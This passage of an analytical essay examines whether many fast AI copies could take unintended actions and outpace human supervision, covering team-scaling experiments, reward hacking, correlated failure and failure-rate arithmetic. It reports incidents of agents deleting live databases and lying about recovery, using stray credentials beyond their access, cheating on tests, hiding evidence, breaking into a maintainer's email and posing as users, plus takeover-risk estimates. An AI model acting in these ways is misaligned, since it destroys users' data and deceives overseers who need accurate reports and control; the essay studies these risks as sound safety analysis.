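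Extra speed helps most with work that involves little waiting, and mathematics is the clearest example. Software comes close, although programs take time to run and users take time to decide what they want. Finding security flaws also comes close, because an agent can usually run the target program on its own machine and see within seconds whether an attack works. Extra speed helps least with work that depends on signatures and replies from other people.

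Biology is an intermediate case, because extra speed shortens design but not physical testing. In August 2026 Anthropic published results on minibinders, small proteins that latch onto a target protein, as many medicines do. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, designing them traditionally takes months per target. Two outside firms made and tested Claude's designs, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts* notes that this physical step still takes weeks. If design once took three months and testing takes one, instant design would make the whole project four times faster. A cleverer or faster designer could shorten the project further only by needing fewer rounds of tests.

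Amdahl's law is too pessimistic because it assumes that a fast worker follows the same plan as a slow one. A fast worker can simulate an experiment before running it, order fifty experiments at once, or extract more from existing data. Yudkowsky imagines a high-speed civilisation shut in a box with slow internet access, whose members would spend much of their time working out how to get faster instruments. He concedes that building those instruments would be slow and could hold progress back for a while. The law therefore gives a fair estimate of the speedup when the plan is fixed, but only a lower bound when the worker is good at replanning.

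### Many tries at one problem

The simplest use for many copies is to give them all the same problem and keep a right answer if one turns up. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a probability p = 1% of succeeding, at least one of 300 tries will succeed 95% of the time. At p = 0.1%, reaching the same 95% takes 3,000 tries. This is the strongest argument for premise 4, because enough copies of an agent that nearly always fails can together succeed nearly every time. But if p = 0, adding more tries doesn't help.

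Someone or something also has to recognise the right answer. If each try has a 1% chance of being right, about three of 300 tries will be. That is enough when a proof checker can test each proof or when it is clear whether an attack worked. But if the only check is a reviewer who mistakenly approves one wrong answer in twenty, about 15 wrong answers will pass along with the three right ones, so only about one in six approved answers will be right. Choosing the most common answer doesn't help either when right answers are this rare, unless the wrong answers all differ from one another.

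The formula also requires the tries to be independent, which is hard to achieve with identical copies. A model that averages 1% on a set of problems, with one try at each, might have a 1% chance of solving every problem. In that case, 300 tries at each would solve about 95% of them. But the model might instead always solve the same 1% of the problems and never solve the rest, in which case 300 tries would still solve only 1%.

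Real copies fall somewhere between the two, and they can be very alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents running the same model started work on a computer game at the same moment. Eighteen of them gave their working copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When other agents had to build "something impressive", over half chose either a compiler that compiles itself or a ray tracer, a program that draws realistic images by following rays of light. Agents on similar projects then hit similar failures, even though they could talk to each other. Different instructions and reading material would make copies more varied, and Anthropic expects agents in the world to differ more than these did, though still less than people.

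Even fully independent tries bring less and less. Many tasks have a score instead of a simple pass or fail, and there the best of N tries is worth roughly

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

where μ is the average score of one try and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. This comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, who assume bell-shaped scores. The logarithm under a square root grows very slowly. Going from 100 tries to 10,000 raises the expected best by only about 1.3 standard deviations. When Wang and colleagues ran about 100 separate agents on each of 12 long tasks, the first 20 had already brought 60% to 94% of the improvement that all 100 would bring. The formula also explains why repeated tries do little for a steady worker. If σ is small, the hundredth attempt looks much like the first.

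### The parallelisation penalty

Copies can also divide a problem among themselves, but they then have to agree on who does what, pass on their results, and wait for each other, and some will duplicate each other's work. Economists describe this loss with an exponent, λ (lambda), so that N workers get as much done in a given time as N^λ workers would without the loss. There is no loss when λ = 1. When λ = 0.5, output grows as the square root of the number of workers, so 10,000 copies do only as much as 100 would without the loss.

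Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. If λ is 0.7, a team of 10,000 copies does the work of about 630. Across his range, a million copies do the work of between 1,000 and 16,000.

An exponent below one also changes the best way to use a stock of chips. By Steinhardt's rule, an operator can exchange 125 copies for one that runs 25 times as fast. Raw output falls to a fifth, but the fast copy doesn't have to coordinate with 124 others. At λ = 0.5 the exchange more than doubles what a large team achieves, and at λ = 0.7 it reduces it by about 15%. The break-even point is two thirds, which is within Ord's range. An operator in a hurry might therefore prefer a smaller, faster workforce, at least for work that involves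 little waiting.

Human groups pay the penalty too. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played a game over the internet against a "World Team". More than 50,000 people took part at some point, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move, with four young chess stars coordinating them. The team played far better than its best members could have done alone, Yudkowsky writes, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. He won after four months and 62 moves. (He had also been reading the team's online discussions, which, as Yudkowsky admits in a footnote, makes the game weaker evidence.)

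AI copies would have had an advantage over the World Team because they could have copied their best player's skill to everyone else. But this helps only if the team has a very good player, and a million copies of an average PhD student would include no one as exceptional in their field as Kasparov was in chess.

Yudkowsky also thinks human science gains remarkably little from additional scientists. One explanation is that discoveries build on earlier ones, so extra people mostly wait for those results. Another is that human institutions waste talent, for instance because old professors hold on to old theories or each organisation has room for only a few important people. He leans towards the second explanation, which would let AI copies do much better than people. Ord's estimate gives some reason to doubt this, because it is close to the figures economists find for human teams. AI agents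 have no tenure or rivals for promotion, yet their penalty for adding workers is about the same, so a good part of that penalty probably comes from the nature of the work rather than from institutions.

### Teams against single agents

A team of ten agents that beats one agent may have won only because it used ten times as much computing. The useful experiments give both sides the same amount of computing, and in those the team usually does no better on short problems. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) found that single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require several linked facts when both used the same number of thinking tokens. Their explanation, from information theory, is that passing a message along can lose information but can't add any, so an agent that already has all the information starts with an advantage.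 They predict that teams catch up when one agent can no longer make good use of everything it has to read, or when the team gets more computing.

*PACE* (2026) pools several hundred comparisons from earlier studies. Teams of agents scored 5.1 percentage points lower on average than one agent that answers several times and combines its answers, and they scored higher in only 24% of 360 comparisons. They did slightly worse even than a single agent answering once, though about half of those comparisons came from one study. But teams did better on searches through financial documents, which are easy to split up, and worse on software and planning tasks whose steps depend on each other.

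*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), however, found two arrangements that beat repeated answers from one agent on a broad set of exam questions, using a comparable amount of computing. Having agents debate their answers gained 1.3 percentage points, and having several models write drafts that further models combine gained 2.7. The gains are small, and they come from reading the amount of computing off a curve instead of fixing it for each question.

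*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a team made up of a planner, an executor and a critic with a single agent, after tuning the prompts of both. They did chores in a simulated household through text commands. When the team got two to three times as much computing, both succeeded on 73.9% of the tasks.

Teams can help more on longer tasks. In a route-planning problem, *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) found that a team reached the target quality in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 32 for one agent and 31 for the best of three separate agents. The team cost about 40% more per run than the single agent on the first map. On a larger version with two floors, the team met both targets in 19 runs, the single agent in 9 and the best of six separate agents in 16. Each team member saw only its own floor, while the single agent had to keep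 track of both and struggled with the size of the problem. This fits Tran and Kiela's prediction. However, the team took about seven minutes, compared with about four and a half for three separate agents, because each round lasted until the slowest member finished.

Wang and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on the effect of using more agents. Their 12 tasks included speeding up programs for AI chips, writing formal proofs and attacking a web browser. A computer program could score every attempt, and each agent had 12 hours. The main model was Qwen3.8-27B, which is small by current standards. With 100 agents, they could run all 100 separately, put all 100 in one team, or form ten teams of ten and keep the best team's result. Team members worked on their own machines and shared a forum for posting notes.

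Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, with scores 27% higher on average. They also beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried one. On two of those four, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents that didn't communicate. On all four, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64.

Agents that share notes do better on average, and running several agents separately raises the chance that one of them gets a lucky good result. On one machine-learning task, a single agent averaged 52.1 points out of 100, the best of ten separate agents averaged 69.1, and a team of ten averaged 79.0. But a large team makes only one attempt, so if it does badly there is no other result to use instead. Adding a manager to assign the work made the teams perform worse.

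How much to split the work depends on the problem. *WybeCoder* (2026), a system that writes programs along with proofs that they are correct, breaks a proof into smaller goals and assigns them to different agents. With this approach, putting more computing into one run worked better than starting a second, independent run until the budget reached about 1,200 model calls. For an agent that worked through the proof in sequence, a second run became the better choice after about 22 calls.

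Security research also shows real gains that are hard to compare fairly. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and 15 open-source software projects, and let them decide where to look for flaws. Agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws this way, while separate agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21. However, the team used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the separate agents' assigned areas. Within those areas, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so it is useful to run both. The team's members also built their own tools and began to specialise, which separate agents can't do to the same extent.

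In that search, an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil anyone else's work, but agents building one large program together can make conflicting changes. When Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to create a fantasy game, older models proposed hundreds of changes that conflicted with each other and never became part of the game. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by rarely editing one another's files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 shared files and still got most of its changes accepted. All the games were bad, regardless of the model or team structure. A long-running swarm at the coding company Cursor got further and built a web browser from scratch, but Lin acknowledges in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the result fell far short of polished software.

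Even a group of four agents can do worse than a single agent if the evidence is split among them. In another of Anthropic's tests, the facts known to all four agents favored the wrong choice, while the facts that favored the right one were each known to only one agent. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups running other models between 17% and 36%. The agents did not share what only they knew or gave in to the apparent majority, as people do in the same experiment.

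Some of these results may soon be out of date. According to Understanding AI, Noam Brown of OpenAI says that earlier reasoning models were trained alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents and gives them tools to exchange messages. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed how well such agents could divide up work that nobody had told them to do.

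Adding agents still brings diminishing returns, even with better training. Understanding AI reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the largest gain came from going from one agent to ten. A hundred agents did far better than ten or thirty within two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. That suggests that extra agents mostly make the work finish sooner. A September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley found one task that a team could complete but a single agent couldn't, even with ample time. One task doesn't settle whether teams can generally do things that a single agent with enough time can't.

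### A search by 950 agents and a proof by 10,000

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a previously unknown enzyme system in 21 hours. The agents searched DNA databases for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They identified more than 200,000, examined about 3,500 more closely and picked the 20 most interesting, according to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*. One agent then noticed a repeating pattern beside the gene for one of these enzymes. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Nobody yet knows what the new system does, and human scientists are carrying out the laboratory work.

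The run used about 210 million tokens, or roughly 220,000 per agent. At 500 tokens per minute of human thought, each agent did a little over seven hours of human-speed thinking in 21 hours, so on average it thought more slowly than a person. Presumably it spent much of the time waiting for searches and programs to finish. The project was fast because many agents worked at once. Anthropic says that an experienced scientist might need weeks to months for such an analysis. If that means one to three working months, the 950 agents finished about 8 to 24 times sooner than the scientist would have. If output grew as the square root of the number of agents, they would have finished about 31 times sooner.

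How much of this the agents did on their own is disputed. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the find to Claude "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the scientists had given the agents five examples of the enzymes and did not publish their exact prompts. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, had come across the same system in 2022 and had also shared unpublished drafts about it with Claude. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't see them.

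Mestre doesn't accuse the company of taking his work. He told CNN he thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests (carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. He considers AI very good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field".

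If Finkelstein is right, the run shows that many agents can greatly speed up a search that experts have directed well. If Anthropic is right, the agents also helped direct the search. Either way, one able person could have found the same result, as Mestre had four years earlier. The run is therefore fairly strong evidence that speed and copying save time, but weak evidence that they let AI do what one able person could not.

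In a much larger run that month, about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down, with speeds growing without limit. They proved that this can happen. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* gives the totals as 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens.

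Those tokens amount to about 500 years of human-speed thinking in under four days. Each agent wrote about 13 million of them, at an average of five times human speed, and sent a message roughly every 20 minutes. At that average speed, even a chain of reasoning that passed from agent to agent for the whole 88 hours would take a person who never slept only about 18 days. So this system, at least, evidently didn't need decades of sequential steps to solve a famous problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

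However, the agents were far better mathematicians than an average PhD student. Brown said he wouldn't attribute even 10% of the credit to the use of many agents, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well, according to Understanding AI. OpenAI hadn't run the comparison because of the cost. So the result reflects the quality of the model more than the number of agents, and it doesn't prove what 10,000 ordinary minds can do.

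### Vinge's dog

All of this assumes that a single copy has some chance of success. The most serious objection to premise 4 is that a copy may have no chance on the problems that matter most. Vinge's speeded-up dog is the extreme case. Its chance of success on each try, p, is zero, so a million such dogs would get no closer to a human insight than one.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter made a similar distinction in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He imagined a society of minds living in a computer simulation. If someone speeds up the computer, the minds and their surroundings speed up together, so the only change anyone inside notices is that the outside world seems slower. People outside see the society progress faster, but none of its members has become more intelligent, because each would still make the same choices in the same situations.

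Speed is an advantage whether or not it counts as intelligence, so Hutter's distinction weakens the argument less than it might seem to. A person who has an hour for each chess move will usually beat an equally skilled opponent who has a minute. Similarly, a mind that is faster than the people around it has more time to consider each of their actions. But the extra time helps only someone who knows how to play chess, which is Vinge's point again.

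The usual reply is that a PhD student, unlike a dog, can read a textbook, learn a method, write down a result and start the next piece of work from there. People probably had much the same brains in the eleventh century as they do today, and they got from there to jet aircraft through a long series of recorded discoveries. A population of PhD-level minds running at high speed could in principle add to such a series quickly, with each copy starting from the notes of earlier ones.

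Some evidence suggests that using more agents can make up for each one being less capable. Wang and colleagues compared teams of their small model with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. For the price of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, the teams did better on four of eight tasks. On a task that involved writing a long formal proof, one small agent averaged 3.5 points out of 100, while the best of eight teams scored 52.0 and the best of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents scored 47.9.

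But the same experiment shows that the advantage can be limited. On the browser-attack task, which has 16 levels, one small agent averaged 3.75 and a team of ten averaged 5.40. The team did clearly better but, on average, still fell short of most of the levels.

The comparison with human history is also weaker than it looks, because civilisation occasionally produced someone like Isaac Newton or the mathematician John von Neumann, and everybody else could learn from what they wrote. Identical copies have the same blind spots, and none will be born more gifted than the others. Yudkowsky observes that many people have tried and failed to understand linear algebra. Such a person, if immortal and never bored, could simulate von Neumann step by step by following written rules on a long paper tape. The simulation would understand linear algebra even though the person still didn't. Writing things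 down extends what a mind can do, but somebody first has to discover rules worth following.

Extra working time can also stop helping. Vinge guessed that a mind running a million times faster than its captors would burn out within a few weeks of their time. A mind that never grows, he wrote, would after a few thousand years look like "a repeating tape loop". Today's agents stall much sooner. On the machine-learning task that Wang and colleagues studied most closely, an agent's average score rose from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve. Two copies that started from different ideas and shared notes for six hours gained 5.4 points, at the same total cost as the twelve-hour run.

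The reply fails completely when nobody can tell a good result from a bad one. If each step in a chain of discoveries is right 99% of the time and nobody catches the mistakes, a chain of 100 steps is free of errors only about 37% of the time. Existing agents are much less reliable than that in open-ended science. In the Carnegie Mellon test, most of the papers they wrote without supervision failed a scientific integrity check. A later copy that relied on those papers would build on experiments that never took place, and running it faster would only produce more made-up results.

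Mathematics, software and the search for security flaws suffer less from this problem than other fields, because a machine can often check each result before the next copy uses it. They also involve the least waiting. Premise 4 is therefore strongest for work that an agent can do and test entirely on a computer, such as breaking into computer systems. It is much weaker for persuading people, running institutions or inventing new physical technology, where the steps are slow, the feedback is poor, and a thousand copies may all make the same wrong guess.

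## Why the actions could be unintended

Ordinary instructions and training are enough to make some of the system's actions unintended, as premise 5 states, even if nobody builds it to be malicious. Its speed and the number of copies then determine how often a rare fault occurs and how many copies have it at the same time.

### Instructions that leave something out

People leave a lot unsaid when they give instructions. A professor who asks a student to free up space on the lab's server doesn't add that the only copy of last year's measurements must stay, because the student would know that. An agent that follows the request literally looks for the largest files, finds the measurements and deletes them.

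Bengio describes this as a gap between the letter and the spirit of a rule, and compares AI systems to companies. People want companies to supply useful things without doing harm. That is hard to enforce, so the rule in practice is to maximise profit within the law. Some companies follow that rule by polluting or by lobbying for weaker laws. In his extreme example, someone asks an AI to fix climate change and it designs a virus that kills much of humanity, because the instructions didn't make clear what counted as harm.

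The virus example is less convincing now than it was in 2023. Current language models can explain why nobody would want that outcome, and they usually infer correctly what everyday requests leave out. But Zvi finds that GPT-6.2 Astra often expands a job beyond what the user asked for.

Explicit instructions don't always prevent unintended actions either. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told it to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent later said it had destroyed months of work in seconds. It also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data.

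### Training for a score

Much of the recent progress in AI comes from "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". A developer gives the model a task whose answer a program can check and has it try hundreds of times. Training then adjusts the weights so that every step of the successful attempts becomes more likely. The program checks only the final answer, so training strengthens attempts in which the model cheated as much as those in which it did the work, as the Hindustan Times explains. This leads to reward hacking, where the model gets a high score in a way that the people who set the task didn't want. Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026) compares this to a pupil who gets the test answers instead of learning the material.

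Cheating can quickly take over during training. Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds once in 1,000 tries, but once in 100 tries the model takes a shortcut that always works, such as reading the answer file. A thousand tries produce about ten successful cheats and one honest success. Training reinforces all eleven, so the shortcut becomes more common in the next round. If the task is impossible to do honestly, training reinforces only the cheats.

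Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says developers use too many of these tasks to inspect each one for loopholes. They also train for persistence, because an agent that gives up on hard tasks is of little use. A persistent agent given an impossible task looks for ways to cheat. According to the Hindustan Times, 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible in the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

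Paul Christiano focused his first Hinton Lecture, a public talk in Toronto on 9 November 2026, on this problem. He heads the Alignment Research Center, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. According to a summary by 80,000 Hours, which republished the lectures, Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. He also argues that when developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping, as one would expect, because a penalty discourages only the cheating that somebody detects.

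"Want" here means that the model tends to do whatever raises its score, even in situations its training never covered; it needn't imply any feeling. A model that had only learned a few tricks would be much less worrying, because the tricks would stop working when its surroundings changed.

Qi and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far the cheating spreads, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*. In August 2026 they trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find and called it "Hacker Opus". It cheated readily on many new tasks, including a replica of the conditions that led to the Hugging Face attack. But it still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, as the ordinary model did. It did these things only when Anthropic told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

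Both sides can use this result. The cheating did not turn into general malice, whereas in a 2025 experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues, a model trained to write insecure code also began to praise Hitler. But the cheating did carry over to any situation that looked like a graded task. Much commercial work looks like that, because companies use automatic tests, performance targets and AI reviewers to check what their agents produce.

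Christiano also concludes that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, by which he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth and nobody can stop them. He says that any number is subjective, but that the chance would be roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. The evidence on reward hacking supports these figures much less than it supports his account of how models come to cheat.

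### Access and resources as subgoals

Most tasks include steps that nobody listed. An agent that has to repair a program may need a password, a faster computer or somebody's approval, and getting these becomes a subgoal. Bengio points out that autonomy can arise in this way from goals that people set, because the system has to work out for itself how to reach them. Access, computing power and money help with almost any task, so agents with different tasks may all try to get them.

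In April 2026 a coding agent ran into a problem with its login credentials during routine work for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. According to the founder, Jer Crane, the agent, which was running Claude Opus 4.6, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume in nine seconds. The volume held the company's live database and its backups.

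Other people can also stand between an agent and its goal. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. According to Christiano's description, reported in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), the agent then hid evidence from the project's maintainer, broke into the maintainer's email, and created a second agent that posed as a user of the software and argued that the request was reasonable. The maintainer rejected the code anyway, according to Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*.

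Christiano argues that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim to take over completely. The agent in the British test did treat a person as an obstacle, over something as small as a code change, but it had no evident ambition beyond the task.

A subgoal normally matters only as long as the task does. An agent with two hours to finish a job may steal a password, but it gains nothing by keeping that access for six months. So subgoals readily explain accidents, but they explain a lasting attempt to gain control only if agents have very long tasks or goals that carry over from one task to the next.

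### How often models do this

Several groups have measured how often models cheat or mislead their users, and the rates vary widely with the test. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model hacked its reward in 0.7% of runs on one set of mostly software tasks, but in 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks. The model could usually see how the research tasks were scored, which probably explains much of the difference.

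In August 2025, OpenAI reported finding deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, on conversations representative of real ChatGPT traffic. Deception included claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done.

Agents cheat much more often when they are openly tempted. For CheatBench, the Center for AI Safety set tasks in ten categories in 2026 and left a file with the finished answer where the agent could find it. Grok 4.6 cheated in 81.5% of cases, and OpenAI's Astra, the most honest model in the test, in 48.2%. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cheated on only 5% of the games but on all the complex reports and knowledge questions. The instructions didn't expressly forbid using the file, so in some cases the agents may have thought they were allowed to. That explanation doesn't fit one of Anthropic's Opus models, which found another agent's results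 after failing seven times to design a protein. It wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy them, then opened the file a second later.

Models also make mistakes that involve no cheating. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and counted a set as passed only if the model got every variant right on all four tries. The same five models passed an average of 85.8% of the sets.

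The exam exaggerates everyday error rates, because each original question was one that at least one model had already got wrong. But the weaker models did far worse, and one passed only 18.6% of the sets. Most organisations can afford to run only cheap, fast models in large numbers, so the largest populations of agents may also be the least reliable.

None of these figures measures how often AI agents cause serious harm. Understanding AI lists a handful of attacks on real targets by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but nobody has published the total number of agent tasks, which is needed to calculate a rate. Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026 that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so test results may also mislead. The rate of one in a million used below is therefore an illustration, and the true rate could be much higher or lower.

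### Rare faults in large populations

The expected number of failures per day is

F = N × m × q

where N is the number of copies, m is the number of tasks each one does in a day, and q is the chance that a task goes badly wrong. Suppose q is one in a million. A worker who does ten tasks a day causes one failure every 100,000 days, or about 274 years. Most such workers would retire without ever causing one. A million copies that each do 100 tasks a day get through 100 million tasks, and they cause about 100 failures daily, or one every 14 minutes. Each copy is as careful as the worker. The number of failures is ten million times higher because there are a million times as many copies and each is ten times as fast.

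By themselves, these 100 failures are less alarming than they sound. At the same failure rate, the 100 million knowledge workers in the United States, each doing ten tasks a day, would cause 1,000 failures a day. The country would cope, because accidents scattered among many workplaces are part of ordinary life. The agents' 100 failures also have to be weighed against the 100 million tasks they did, which include a lot of useful work. A population of identical copies is more dangerous than a human workforce of the same output mainly because its failures may not be scattered.

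### Correlated failure

Copies of a model share their weights, so a situation that causes one to make a mistake is likely to cause the others to make it too, whereas people make different mistakes because they have different training, habits and moods. Many copies can therefore make the same mistake at the same moment, which is called correlated failure. The trigger might be a misleading web page that thousands of agents read, a software update that changes what a command does, or a poorly worded instruction that a company sends to its entire fleet.

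In the example above, each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure on a given day. If failures are independent, the daily total stays close to 100, with a standard deviation of about 10, and a day with 200 failures practically never happens. If any two copies' failures have a correlation of ρ (rho), the standard deviation becomes roughly

√(100 × (1 + Nρ))

If a million copies average 100 failures a day and the correlation between any two copies' failures is only 0.01, the standard deviation of the daily total is about 1,000. The correlation doesn't change the average, but it means that most days have few failures and some have thousands.

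Whether this matters depends on how the harms combine, which an average rate of harm doesn't show. If each failure loses one customer's order, a thousand failures in a day do about as much harm as a thousand spread over ten days. But if each failure shuts down one company's payments, a country can cope with a hundred a day for ten days much more easily than with a thousand at once, because companies can normally turn to suppliers and banks that are still working.

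Copies don't all fail together, because models choose each token partly at random. The results of *Humanity's First Exam* give an idea of how often their mistakes coincide. A model must give sixteen correct answers to pass a set. If mistakes were spread randomly across questions, a model that is right 97% of the time would pass about 61% of the sets (0.97¹⁶). The best models passed 85.8%, so their mistakes must be concentrated in a minority of questions. Yet they reached 100% when one right answer in four tries was enough. If a million copies all met one of these questions, many would therefore probably get it wrong and the rest would get it right.

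Agents can also spread a fault by communicating. The Hindustan Times reports that more than 90% of the active OpenAI agents dropped their assigned work to join the attack on Hugging Face. Shared weights can't fully explain this, because the agents were exchanging messages. Still, a human workforce would probably have included more people who refused or reported the others.

### Reasons to expect fewer faults

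Many people doubt that language models have goals. They think a model only predicts the next token, which in practice means imitating people, and that a model that imitates a helpful person will be helpful. It has no hunger or fear of death. Bengio notes that evolution had to give animals a strong survival instinct, but nobody has to give one to a machine, and he argues that nobody should.

This is a good argument against an AI that hates people or clings to life, but it is weaker against the three routes to unintended action, which need no such drive. *AI 2027* replies, as retold in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, that imitation was only the first stage of training. Companies wanted agents, so they added training that rewards success at coding, hacking and games. This can instil a tendency to pursue success even if imitation alone would not. *The Hugging Face Incident* also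 argues that the agents could be misaligned even if they were only doing what OpenAI told them to do. Misalignment was always expected to work that way, since a machine that turns the whole world into paperclips would also be following its instructions.

Most faults so far have been harmless or reversible. Lemkin recovered his database, and the code that Mythos 5 submitted never became part of the project. Christiano himself said in October that incidents like the Hugging Face attack had caused "very small-scale harms", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. In many of the attacks, the developers or testers had switched off the model's usual cybersecurity guardrails. Understanding AI expects that the public versions of these models would almost certainly refuse requests to carry out such attacks.

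Better training lowers the rate of faults. By OpenAI's count, deception fell by more than half from o3 to GPT-5, and Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam within six months. But the number of copies is growing too, and failures will increase unless the fault rate falls at least as fast as that number grows. If a given budget pays for ten times as many copies each year and the fault rate only halves, failures increase fivefold a year.

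The economics blogger Nicholas Decker expects AI to become safe by default, with developers managing this problem as engineers have managed air safety. Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* quotes him arguing that nobody has a grand theory of why aircraft crash. Engineers find a fault such as metal fatigue, require inspections and move on to the next one. They also test ahead of time and build in spare systems.

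Astral Codex Ten replies with a story in which Decker falls into Hell and has to work for demons who are very slow and not especially bright. They beat him for every mistake and every attempt to escape, so he learns to avoid both. Then they plan to make a million copies of him and give the copies superhuman strength. The demons could infer little from his good behaviour about what he would do once his copies outnumbered them. The story shows how correcting visible faults can hide a conflict, but it assumes that the worker already wants to escape, which Decker's side denies about AI. Decker's approach is sensible for accidents, which don't require a hidden wish, and the remaining question is how far it can reduce their rate.

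### What rate would be low enough

The tolerable rate depends on the number of tasks and on how bad a failure would be. A company with good backups might accept one deleted database a day across all its customers. One regional power failure a year would be too many for most governments, and an accident that nobody could reverse should be rarer than one a century. If each copy does 100 tasks a day, the highest acceptable failure rates per task are these:

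| Copies | For one failure a day | For one a year | For one a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 37 million | 1 in 3.7 billion |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 3.7 billion | 1 in 370 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 37 billion | 1 in 3.7 trillion |

Each rate covers only failures of the given severity. If one fault in a thousand is serious, the overall fault rate can be a thousand times the rate of serious faults.

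Developers can't confirm the lowest of these rates by testing. After n trial tasks without a failure, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. To show that a million copies will cause no more than one serious failure a year, they would need about 110 billion trial tasks without a serious failure, and the million copies would take three years to run them.

Aviation has the same difficulty. Regulators require any system failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and no manufacturer can test an airliner for that long before selling it. Manufacturers meet this requirement by combining systems that fail independently. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours.

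A second AI that checks the first gives this benefit only if it makes different mistakes. With the million copies in the example above, a checker that misses one fault in a thousand cuts the failures from 100 a day to one every ten days. If the checker is another copy of the same model and shares its blind spots, it might miss half the faults and leave 50 failures a day. Simpler safeguards can be more independent. A bank's fixed limit on transfers doesn't depend on the model's judgment, and neither does a backup that the agent has no permission to delete. PocketOS had backups, but the command that deleted its database also deleted them.

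## Why human supervision falls behind

Premise 6 is that people cannot notice unwanted actions and stop them in time. Anyone supervising a process has to repeatedly notice what is happening, understand it, decide what to do, and act. Chin and colleagues describe much the same loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and show how each part can fail. For example, a supervisor's information may be out of date, or an intervention may come at the wrong moment.

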